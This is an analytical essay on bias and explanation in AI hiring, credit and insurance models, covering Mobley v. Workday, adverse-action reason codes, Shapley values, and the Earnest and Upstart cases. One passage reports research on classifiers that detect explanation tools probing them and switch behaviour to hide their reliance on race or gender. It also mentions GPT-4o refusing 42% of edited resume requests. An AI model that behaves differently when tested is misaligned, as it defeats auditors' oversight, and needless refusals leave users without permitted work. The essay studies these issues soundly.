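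Deleting the names necessarily eliminated the gap, because nothing else distinguished the two applicants. It also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests. Deletion would be less effective on real resumes, which differ in many other ways. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite research in which hobbies and languages reintroduced bias after the names were deleted.

A paired test can also miss a model's reliance on other features, because it varies only the attribute under test. If a model marks down graduates of historically Black colleges, it marks down both applicants in a pair who attended one, and the test shows no gap. The test also misses reliance on features unrelated to race or sex. The language models that preferred AI-written resumes would treat two copies of an AI-written resume alike, even with different names at the top.

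A paired test can show that a model uses one named feature, so it is a good way to check a list of banned features one at a time. It cannot show that the features still in use are relevant to the job. An auditor could vary those too, for instance by adding two years of experience and seeing whether the answer changes, but this would only show that the model uses experience. Validating that experience predicts good work requires data on people who did the job.

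### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit can, in principle, force a company to produce such evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and got none of them. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Mobley's resume lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue this could have indicated his race.

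The dispute now centres on three tools. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application, then grades the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job. Fetch searches past applicants and suggests some of them to recruiters. An earlier version of the complaint also challenged a connection between Workday's platform and pymetrics, alleging that training on a company's existing staff would reproduce a homogeneous workforce. Workday replied that the connection only gave employers access to other companies' products.

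Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). This amounts to claiming that the technology follows an allowed list. The claim is reasonable in theory for Candidate Skills Match, because the employer names the skills in its own posting. But it needs checking, and the plaintiffs cannot see the checks that Workday has run.

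In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because the company's lawyers selected the data to give legal advice. The judge held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday does not legally control. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing for the same protection. If companies take this advice, fewer will open their code and data to outsiders as pymetrics did.

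On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the plaintiffs' latest amendments. She let them sue under California law even over jobs outside California, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff continue with a claim that the software can screen people out by using proxies for illness, such as medical leave and gaps in employment. It is hard to tell from a resume whether a gap is relevant to the job, because a two-year gap might mean that someone's skills are out of date or that they were having cancer treatment.

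This part of the ruling was procedural. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin decided that the new allegations fell within the changes she had already permitted. She did not find that the software uses such proxies. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that lets applicants bring disparate-impact claims over age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

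The plaintiffs asked in September to represent a class of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that it is a software vendor and that its customers decide whom to reject. Two companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

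The argument that the tools are separate has some merit, since evidence that Spotlight disadvantages older applicants would do little to show that Candidate Skills Match does too. At the preliminary stage in 2025, Lin instead treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy with a common question about its effects. But she was relying mainly on the plaintiffs' allegations then, and will now examine the evidence more strictly.

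Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged tool and nearly 500 that had not. But people join a suit like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would consist of rejections whether or not the tools were biased. A useful comparison would include applicants who succeeded.

Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. It also says that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes. Without proof of causation, the plaintiffs' disparate-impact claims would fail.

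The argument over whether the vendor or the customer makes the decision matters beyond this case, because each can blame the other. Mills reports that Connecticut has blocked one way of doing this since October 2026 by barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

On 9 March 2027 Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion to represent a class and Workday's motion to break up the age group. The hearing will settle only who can sue together. The court would consider whether the tools judge applicants on relevant features only if the plaintiffs go on to prove a disparity. The defence would then have to show that the practice is job-related for the race, sex and disability claims. For the age claims, federal law requires only a reasonable factor other than age.

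## The reasons US lenders must give when they refuse credit

Most US employers can reject a job applicant without giving a reason, so plaintiffs such as Derek Mobley have to go to court to look for one. Lenders must give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending that Congress amended in 1976 to add this requirement. They do so in an adverse-action notice, which shows some of the features that counted against the applicant. But the law does not require those features to be relevant, and they can be hard to identify when the lender uses a complex model.

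### What a notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. Under section 1002.9, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. If it only explains how to request them, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* also sets looser rules for businesses. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

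Under the CFPB's definitions, adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening one customer's terms without doing the same to everyone with that kind of account, and denying a request for a higher credit limit.

A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they scored too low or did not meet its internal standards. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors the system scored and must include every principal reason. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

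The lender does not have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

### Disclosure without relevance

The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason. A lender that marked someone down for an old car must disclose this even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. Disclosing it meets the lender's duty under section 1002.9, and the applicant can't use that section to argue that the car should not have counted.

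The rest of Regulation B mostly works by listing what is banned. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, lets a lender "consider any information obtained" unless the lender uses it to discriminate on a prohibited basis such as race, sex or religion.

Regulation B has a separate test for whether a scoring system is statistically sound. The system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests. Its developers must have used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it, and the lender must keep revalidating it and adjust it if it stops predicting well. This resembles the criterion validation of an employment test. But it applies to the system as a whole, so a scorecard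 could pass while containing a factor that adds nothing to its predictions.

A system that fails the test is still lawful, and the main consequence is a tighter limit on how it may use age. A system that passes may use age as a predictor, as long as being 62 or over does not count against an applicant. The regulation classes every other system as "judgmental", and a judgmental system may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", which means information with a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. A lender does not have to meet this relevance requirement before scoring a feature such as the applicant's car.

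### The withdrawn guidance on AI

The CFPB once advised lenders on notices for decisions made by AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned against just ticking the closest match on the agency's sample form. According to the passage that Compliance Alliance reprints, a lender that looks only at bank references should write "insufficient bank references", because the form's "insufficient credit references" is too broad.

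Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), and the agency said it would keep reviewing the documents.

The circulars interpreted duties that exist without them. The April 2026 rule, which among other things removed disparate impact from Regulation B with effect from 21 July, did not amend section 1002.9 or the commentary on it. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, lists adverse-action notices among the parts that the rule left alone. A lender that uses machine learning therefore owes applicants the same accurate, specific reasons as before, but has less official help in working out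 what they are. (EU consumer credit law also has a duty to explain, which applies whenever automated processing is "involved" in the scoring, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes.)

### Turning a score into reasons

Lenders usually keep a stock phrase, or reason code, for each factor in a scoring system. To write a notice, they rank the factors by how much each one hurt the applicant and send the phrases for the top-ranked factors. The ranking depends on what they compare the applicant with.

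Suppose a scorecard awards points for credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use), account age and recent inquiries by other lenders. An applicant scores 55 in total, and the pass mark is just under 80.

| | Credit utilisation | Account age | Recent inquiries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 25 | 10 | 55 |
| Maximum points | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 30 | 38 | 12 | 80 |
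| Shortfall from the maximum | 40 | 15 | 10 | 65 |
| Shortfall from the average | 10 | 13 | 2 | 25 |

The main reason for refusing the same applicant on the same scorecard depends on the comparison the lender uses. It is utilisation, by a wide margin, if the lender compares the applicant's points with the maximum, and account age if the lender compares them with the points of people who just passed.

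Comparing with the maximum tends to pick out whichever factor carries the most points. Even the people who just passed scored 30 points below the maximum on utilisation, so nearly everyone this lender refused would get the same first reason. Comparing with the average better shows how this applicant differed from the people who got the loan.

The commentary describes two methods. One compares the applicant's scores with the averages for people at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with the averages for all applicants. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. But the two methods can rank the factors differently. If all applicants averaged 36, 37 and 14 points, the shortfalls would be 16, 12 and 4, which puts utilisation first again.

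A lender that uses three factors could avoid the problem by naming all of them, but when a scorecard has fifteen, the lender leaves some out, and the ranking determines which ones.

### Shapley values

The scorecard is additive, meaning that the points for one factor do not depend on the others, but many newer models are not. A gradient-boosted model, for instance, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and high utilisation may matter much more in a two-year-old credit file than in a fifteen-year-old one. Utilisation then has no fixed number of points. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022), proposes a way to compute reasons for models like this.

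Their method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The lender starts with a reference record, such as that of an approved applicant. It switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values and notes how much the score moves at each step. Because the size of a step can depend on which factors have already switched, the lender repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. For factor *j*, the Shapley value is

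φ(*j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *m* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *j*. The term *v*(*S*) is the change in the score when only the factors in *S* have switched. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the factors in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. The values for all the factors add up to the whole gap in score between the applicant and the reference. Six factors require 64 model evaluations and twenty require more than a million, so lenders with long lists have to group factors or approximate.

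*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. An applicant's score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

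Whichever of credit history and utilisation switches first adds nothing, and the other then adds 4. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries.

Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. Suppose the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference. This applicant is 9.5 above it. Correcting only utilisation brings that down to 5.5, so the lender approves the loan. Correcting only delinquency leaves 6.5 and correcting only inquiries leaves 7, so the lender still refuses. If the credit bureau had misreported the utilisation figure, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

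The obvious alternative to Shapley values, ranking each factor by how much the score changes when the lender corrects it alone, fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the other in place, so the score doesn't change and the ranking gives neither problem any weight. Shapley values would at least split the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement rule, and conclude that a lender using Shapley values still has to justify how they divide joint effects.

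### The choice of reference

On an additive scorecard, a Shapley value is the difference in points between the applicant and the reference. The disagreement in the earlier table between using the maximum and using the average as the reference therefore carries over to complex models. Nair and colleagues discuss several references and illustrate their method with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval cutoff, since applicants want to know why they fell short of it. That seems right, and it matches the commentary's comparison with people who barely passed.

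The main reason for a refusal can still depend on which approved applicants the lender chooses for comparison. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated a population of credit records, refused the riskiest 20%, and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. Delinquency contributed most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of narrow passers. Revolving credit contributed most when the comparison was with narrow passers who had more similar delinquency histories and used an average of 27% of their revolving credit.

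The change occurs because delinquency explains less of the difference when the comparison group has delinquencies too. A lender could defend using either group, and the Shapley calculation gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Correlated inputs

Credit files record the same facts in several ways, and this duplication can also change which reasons appear on a notice. Suppose the lender stores the delinquency that added 3 to the earlier applicant's score in two columns, and the model gives them equal weight. Each column then has a Shapley value of 1.5. Both rank below all the other factors, so a notice that lists two reasons omits the delinquency.

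Switching correlated factors separately can also produce impossible records. Utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so if a record combines one person's utilisation with another's balance and limit, the numbers may not match. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by switching all three as a block. But the lender cannot tell from the block's Shapley value whether to write that the balance was too high or the limit too low.

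Another approach fills in the missing factors with values typical of people who share the applicant's other characteristics. This avoids impossible records, but it can attribute part of the result to a factor the model never uses, because that factor is correlated with one the model does use. A notice based on these attributions could name a factor that the system did not score, which the commentary forbids.

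A large Shapley value also does not show that a factor is relevant to default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure relevance separately, by how much a factor changes the estimated risk once the lender knows everything else in the file. In their illustration, people with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and adding the applicant's revolving-credit data raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, which multiplies them by 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25, 0.81, is the conditional weight of evidence.

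This comes close to a formula for relevance in the predictive sense, but deleting every factor that scores zero would be a mistake. The two columns that record the same delinquency both score zero, because each adds nothing once the lender knows the other, and deleting both would remove the information altogether. The measure is also hard to estimate for factors with weak effects. In any case, section 1002.9 requires lenders to give the factors that drove the score, whether or not those factors carried any information about default.

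### Explanations that misstate the model

Other experiments have examined how a dishonest lender could hide its reasons. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation tools, work by feeding a model altered versions of a real case and measuring how the output changes; SHAP does this to estimate Shapley values. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes classifiers that relied on race or gender for real records but switched to a harmless feature when they detected the artificial ones. In most cases, SHAP ranked the harmless feature as the most important. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) applies the same kind of test to newer explanation methods, using German credit data among other datasets. The rigged model has only one true reason for its decisions, so the right explanation is known in advance.

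These experiments show that a lender could build a model that recognises when someone is testing it, and so deceive someone who relies on the tools. Few lenders would do this, so the experiments do not show how often ordinary notices are wrong.

A lender can also get a more convenient explanation without changing the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) uses a hypothetical 30-year-old borrower, Ann. If the explanation treats her age as "under 50" instead of using the exact number, age becomes less important in the SHAP result, though the classifier is the same. A vendor worried about a challenge over age could try different groupings until it found one that made age look less important. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a cruder method, in which a bank automatically discards any explanation that mentions a feature it is illegal to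 use.

To catch this, an auditor would need a test of whether an explanation is accurate, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One checks whether the named features are enough by themselves to produce the decision. Another checks whether removing them changes the decision. Suppose an applicant has two defaults on file, either of which would lead to refusal. An explanation that names only one default does well on the first test, because that default is enough for a refusal, but badly on the second, because the applicant would still be refused without it. The commentary's phrase "accurately describe" does not specify which test the notice has to pass.

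### Whether approximate reasons are good enough

A lender could reply that a notice does not need this much precision. It lists a handful of factors without amounts, so an error in a Shapley value matters only if it changes which factors are listed. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, a notice with four reasons would have listed every factor, including utilisation. Applicants also have another way to find mistakes. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit report must disclose this, and the applicant can get a free copy and check every entry.

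Approximate reasons also give regulators something to test. If a lender says it refused someone because of recent credit inquiries, an examiner can rerun the application with fewer inquiries and see whether the score improves. This paired test checks a single stated reason without needing a theory of how to divide joint effects. Without a notice, the examiner would not know which feature to test first.

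This defence works well for notices as a way to help applicants, but less well for their other purpose. Congress also wanted notices to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. For that, a notice has to include the real reason even when it is embarrassing. An honest approximation will sometimes omit a factor by accident, but a lender with something to hide can choose the method, the reference and the grouping that omit a particular factor every time. Rerunning the stated reasons would not expose the omission, because they may all be true.

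Requiring lenders to choose their method and reference group before they see any applications would remove some of this freedom. Regulation B does not require this, and the commentary deliberately leaves the choice of method open. Lenders still need to give honest reasons, because they remain liable for deliberately using a proxy for a protected trait. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* therefore advises lenders that documenting and explaining their models will still matter.

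Regulators will also collect fewer denial reasons from lenders. An applicant who gets a notice cannot tell whether the lender gave the same reason to people with better records, but comparing reasons across many applications could reveal this. In May 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the CFPB dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans because it considered collecting them an unnecessary burden.

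## School default rates in lending and outside data in insurance

A lender can give honest reasons for a refusal and still rely on facts the applicant had no control over. For example, some student lenders have scored applicants partly on how often other people from the same college failed to repay their loans. That figure may well predict default, but lenders, insurers and regulators disagree about whether a predictive variable also needs an acceptable reason behind it.

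### College default rates at Earnest

The US Department of Education produces a cohort default rate for each college, the average rate at which the college's borrowers default on their loans. Earnest, a private student lender, used this rate to score applicants for refinancing until September 2017. Its staff chose the scorecard's variables and weights themselves because they expected these to predict default.

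The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled the state's case against Earnest, alleges that the school default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and had no firm procedure for checking whether a variable predicted default. Earnest then designed its model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce the refinancing model's decisions, so any bias in the old scores could have carried over. Applicants may not have known that their college had counted against them, because the list of refusal reasons that staff chose from sometimes left out educational variables.

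Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (10 July 2025). It must now test its underwriting models for discrimination every year and keep the inputs, model prediction and decision for each application, along with the repayment history of each loan it makes. These records would let an examiner check whether a variable predicts default among the people Earnest approved, but not among those it refused. Because the case settled, no court decided whether a lender may use a college's default rate to score applicants.

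### Upstart and the test for proxies

Upstart's lending platform uses machine learning and data on applicants' education to assess them for personal loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants who had attended minority-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this, but that December it made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

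Before the testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by the average SAT and ACT scores of their entrants and began grouping them by what their graduates earned. Earnings are more obviously connected to repayment, since people repay loans out of income. Upstart also adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges and other colleges had equal averages. Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like another college whose graduates earn $55,000. If the $10,000 gap affects repayment, this adjustment deliberately discards some predictive information.

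The monitor then looked for close proxies, which are variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they correlate with a protected trait. Far fewer variables meet this definition than carry some information about the trait. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the monitor's final report, found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs could identify applicants aged 62 or over, but they also predicted repayment for other reasons. The monitor could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, and those could act as proxies even if no single input does.

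### The search for a less discriminatory model

A model can approve one group much less often than another even without a close proxy for group membership. Upstart's approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of its rate for white applicants, and 90% was the monitor's threshold for investigating further.

Under the disparate-impact test, the lender would next have to show that the model serves a legitimate business need. The monitor assumed that Upstart could do this, noting that lenders usually do so by showing that a model or variable predicts something relevant, such as default. The remaining question was whether there was a "less discriminatory alternative", meaning another model that could meet the same need with a smaller disparity.

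Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the third of the monitor's four reports, describes the search. The monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's existing variables and adjusted the training settings. It retrained the model each time and measured its error and its approval rates. Its rules excluded alternatives that created significant new disparities for another group or predicted risk meaningfully less well for any group. However, it never checked how well the model it came closest to recommending predicted risk for each group.

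Two of the candidates show the tradeoff the improvement might have involved. Upstart keeps its formula for measuring error confidential, so people outside the company can learn little from the points in the first row.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
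| Their expected annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group the monitor tested to at least 90% of the comparison group's approval rate. Upstart would have collected more in fees under either model, while the banks and investors who fund the loans would have borne the direct losses.

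The profit estimates probably overstate those losses, because they assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every borrower's risk correctly. If an alternative approves someone whom the existing model wrongly rates as risky, the estimate counts a loss that would not happen. When the monitor checked borrowers from 2017 and early 2018, it found that all three models predicted too many defaults, Model 4 by the smallest margin.

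Model 2 was also about as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default. Model 4 missed more defaulters, but a larger share of the people it flagged did default. Upstart's error score covers early repayment as well as default, because a borrower who pays off a loan early costs the investor interest. Some of Model 2's extra error may therefore come from predicting early repayment less well, although the monitor's test of default would not have caught every small error in the probabilities. Whether the extra error matters depends partly on whether a lender may reject people because they are likely to repay early. The monitor noted that the law on what counts as a legitimate interest in lending is unsettled.

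The public report leaves out commercially sensitive details, so it is also unclear how much of the cost came from dropping variables and how much from changing the training settings.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead asked Upstart to use the same method on future models. Upstart accepted nearly all of the method, but not the rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

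Under the monitor's rule, an alternative model is accurate enough if its error falls within the range the existing model might plausibly produce. To estimate this range, the monitor split Upstart's loan data into five parts. It trained the model on four, measured the error on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. From the variation in the results, it calculated that the average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way, at a 68% confidence level. Model 2's error fell inside this range, but Model 4's did not.

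Upstart instead compares the two models directly on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on the five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative does exactly 5 points worse on each. The existing model's average is 500, with an uncertainty of about 7 points. The alternative's average of 505 is within that range, so it passes the monitor's test even though it did worse on every part. The range mostly reflects how some parts of the data are harder to predict for both models.

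Upstart has the better statistical argument if the aim is to establish whether one model is less accurate. The monitor replies that a real difference may still be too small to matter in practice. In one experiment, a less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the years used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. It did better on two of the five parts of the later data. These results support the monitor, but not conclusively, because the monitor had used some of the later data to decide which variables to remove.

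The monitor's range is still an odd measure of what a lender can afford, because it depends on the number of test results. With fifteen results instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points, but the same alternative would cost investors just as much. A limit based on the expected loss of profit would be easier to defend. Upstart typically requires an improvement of at least one point before it replaces a model, which suggests it could tolerate a loss of about one point. A limit set at that level would exclude Model 2.

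But if an alternative must be just as accurate as the existing model, most searches will fail. Developers tune the existing model to minimize the chosen measure of error, so almost any change will make it look slightly worse. Relman Colfax warned that testing under such a rule could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible, and that its stricter rule can still reduce disparities substantially. The monitor did not verify the second claim.

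### New York's demand for a rational link

Insurance regulators in New York consider more than whether a variable is predictive. In July 2024 the state's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains that outside data includes anything that supplements or stands in for traditional underwriting information, as well as "lifestyle indicators", but excludes driving records, prescription data and criminal history searches.

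According to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024), insurers must have actuarial support for the data they use and show that the data has a statistically significant and rational link to the insured risk. They must also check whether the data acts as a proxy for a protected class. The circular interprets existing insurance law without changing it.

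An insurer must document a three-step assessment (Alston & Bird, 2024). It first tests whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class or on similarly situated customers. If so, it looks for a "legitimate, lawful, and fair" explanation. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory alternative (Mayer Brown, 2024). The insurer may run these tests on data it already has or can reasonably infer, so it does not have to ask customers their race. Suitable measures include ratios of favourable outcomes and an analysis of which variables drive a disparity, according to JD Supra's summary of the circular.

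Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, instead bars insurers from using outside data that correlates with race or another protected trait if the resulting harm to that group exceeds the data's reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. The test therefore compares the size of a disparity with the difference in risk. If a variable raised a group's premiums by 10% and the group's claims also cost 10% more, the insurer might pass the test without explaining why the variable works. The state has also made rules on how insurers govern their use of such data, starting with life insurance.

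### How a regulator could test "rational"

An insurer can usually think of some explanation for a correlation, so a regulator needs a way to show that an explanation is wrong. One way is to work out what else would be true if the explanation were right, and check whether it is.

Suppose a life insurer finds that subscribers to a running magazine die at a lower rate than other customers, and explains that subscribers exercise more. The regulator suspects that they are just richer. Suppose also that 80% of subscribers and 20% of non-subscribers have high incomes. Each year, 2 in 1,000 high-income customers and 6 in 1,000 low-income customers die, whether or not they subscribe.

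The death rate for subscribers is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 per 1,000. For non-subscribers it is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2. The subscribers' rate is 46% lower, and with enough customers the difference would be highly statistically significant. But among people with similar incomes, a subscription doesn't predict a lower death rate, so the explanation about exercise is wrong.

The regulator could make the same comparison within racial groups. This would catch a variable like the postcode in the earlier hiring example, which predicted past decisions only because it indicated the applicant's group. But New York insurers may have to infer customers' race from other information, and errors in those estimates could hide a proxy or make a variable that isn't a proxy look like one.

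If the explanation about exercise holds up, the insurer may be able to measure fitness directly. The subscription should then lose most of its predictive power, and the insurer would have less reason to keep using it. A lender can test a college's default rate the same way. If the rate predicts default because some colleges leave their graduates with low incomes, it should add little once the lender knows what an applicant earns.

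These tests can show that an explanation is false, but not whether a true one is acceptable. In the magazine example, the insurer could instead say that richer people live longer. That would be correct, but the regulator would still have to decide whether charging poorer customers more for that reason is "fair".

### Who pays when a variable goes

Insurers and lenders argue that removing a predictive variable makes other customers pay more. Suppose an insurer has two equally large groups, with expected claims of $800 and $1,200 per customer a year. If it can no longer tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $1,000 to cover claims, so each low-risk customer pays $200 more. If a quarter of the low-risk group then leaves, the average claim among the remaining customers rises to about $1,029, and the price has to rise again.

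This is a sound objection to removing information that nothing else can replace. When other variables carry much of the same information, the loss is smaller, as Model 2 suggests. But the Upstart figures come from one lender's data and do not show what an insurer would lose.

Upstart also argued that its model was not the source of the racial gap in approvals. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called the gap an industry-wide challenge "driven by decades of racial inequities", including in credit scores. That may explain the gap, but it does not justify a lender keeping a model if a similarly accurate one would reduce the gap.

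Critics of educational variables object to judging people by group averages. If 15% of a college's borrowers default, the other 85% get worse scores because of those defaults. Democratic senators raised a similar concern with Upstart and other lenders in 2020. Taken literally, the objection to group averages would rule out nearly all prediction, because even a credit score compares an applicant with other people who have similar records. The objection is more persuasive when a lender could use the applicant's own record instead. People refinancing student loans often have an income and a repayment history, so their college's default rate should improve a prediction less than it would for an eighteen-year-old with neither.

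Consumer Reports' *CR Comment Letter on NY DFS Circular on Use of AI* (2024) makes a different argument, that insurers should base prices on the risk a customer poses and not on how much the customer will pay "without defecting". A record of never shopping around may predict profit very well without indicating how likely the customer is to crash a car. Consumer Reports also wanted insurers to be required to look proactively for less discriminatory algorithms.

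### What the law still requires of lenders

Federal credit rules have moved away from requiring that search. Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977, when the Federal Reserve Board wrote the rules. The Board relied on congressional reports saying that courts should apply *Griggs*, the employment case that created disparate-impact liability, to credit. Under that test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate, for instance by rejecting a less discriminatory model that would have met its business needs equally well.

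The CFPB removed this test effective 21 July 2026, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no language about the effects of a lender's practices. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, the same wording as the employment law in *Griggs*, and that regulators had accepted the effects test for nearly 50 years. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows the test. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

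Regulation B still forbids proxies, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected trait. A lender that adopted a college's default rate purely to predict repayment would not violate the revised rule, however large the disparity, and would not have to look for an alternative.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance is suing in Washington, and its lawyers include Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the other case in that state on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

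The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and borrowers can still bring them over mortgages and other loans secured on a home. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but this would not change the Act. The Act does not cover student loans or unsecured personal loans, so applicants to lenders like Earnest and Upstart depend mainly on state law for such claims unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of the credit statute.

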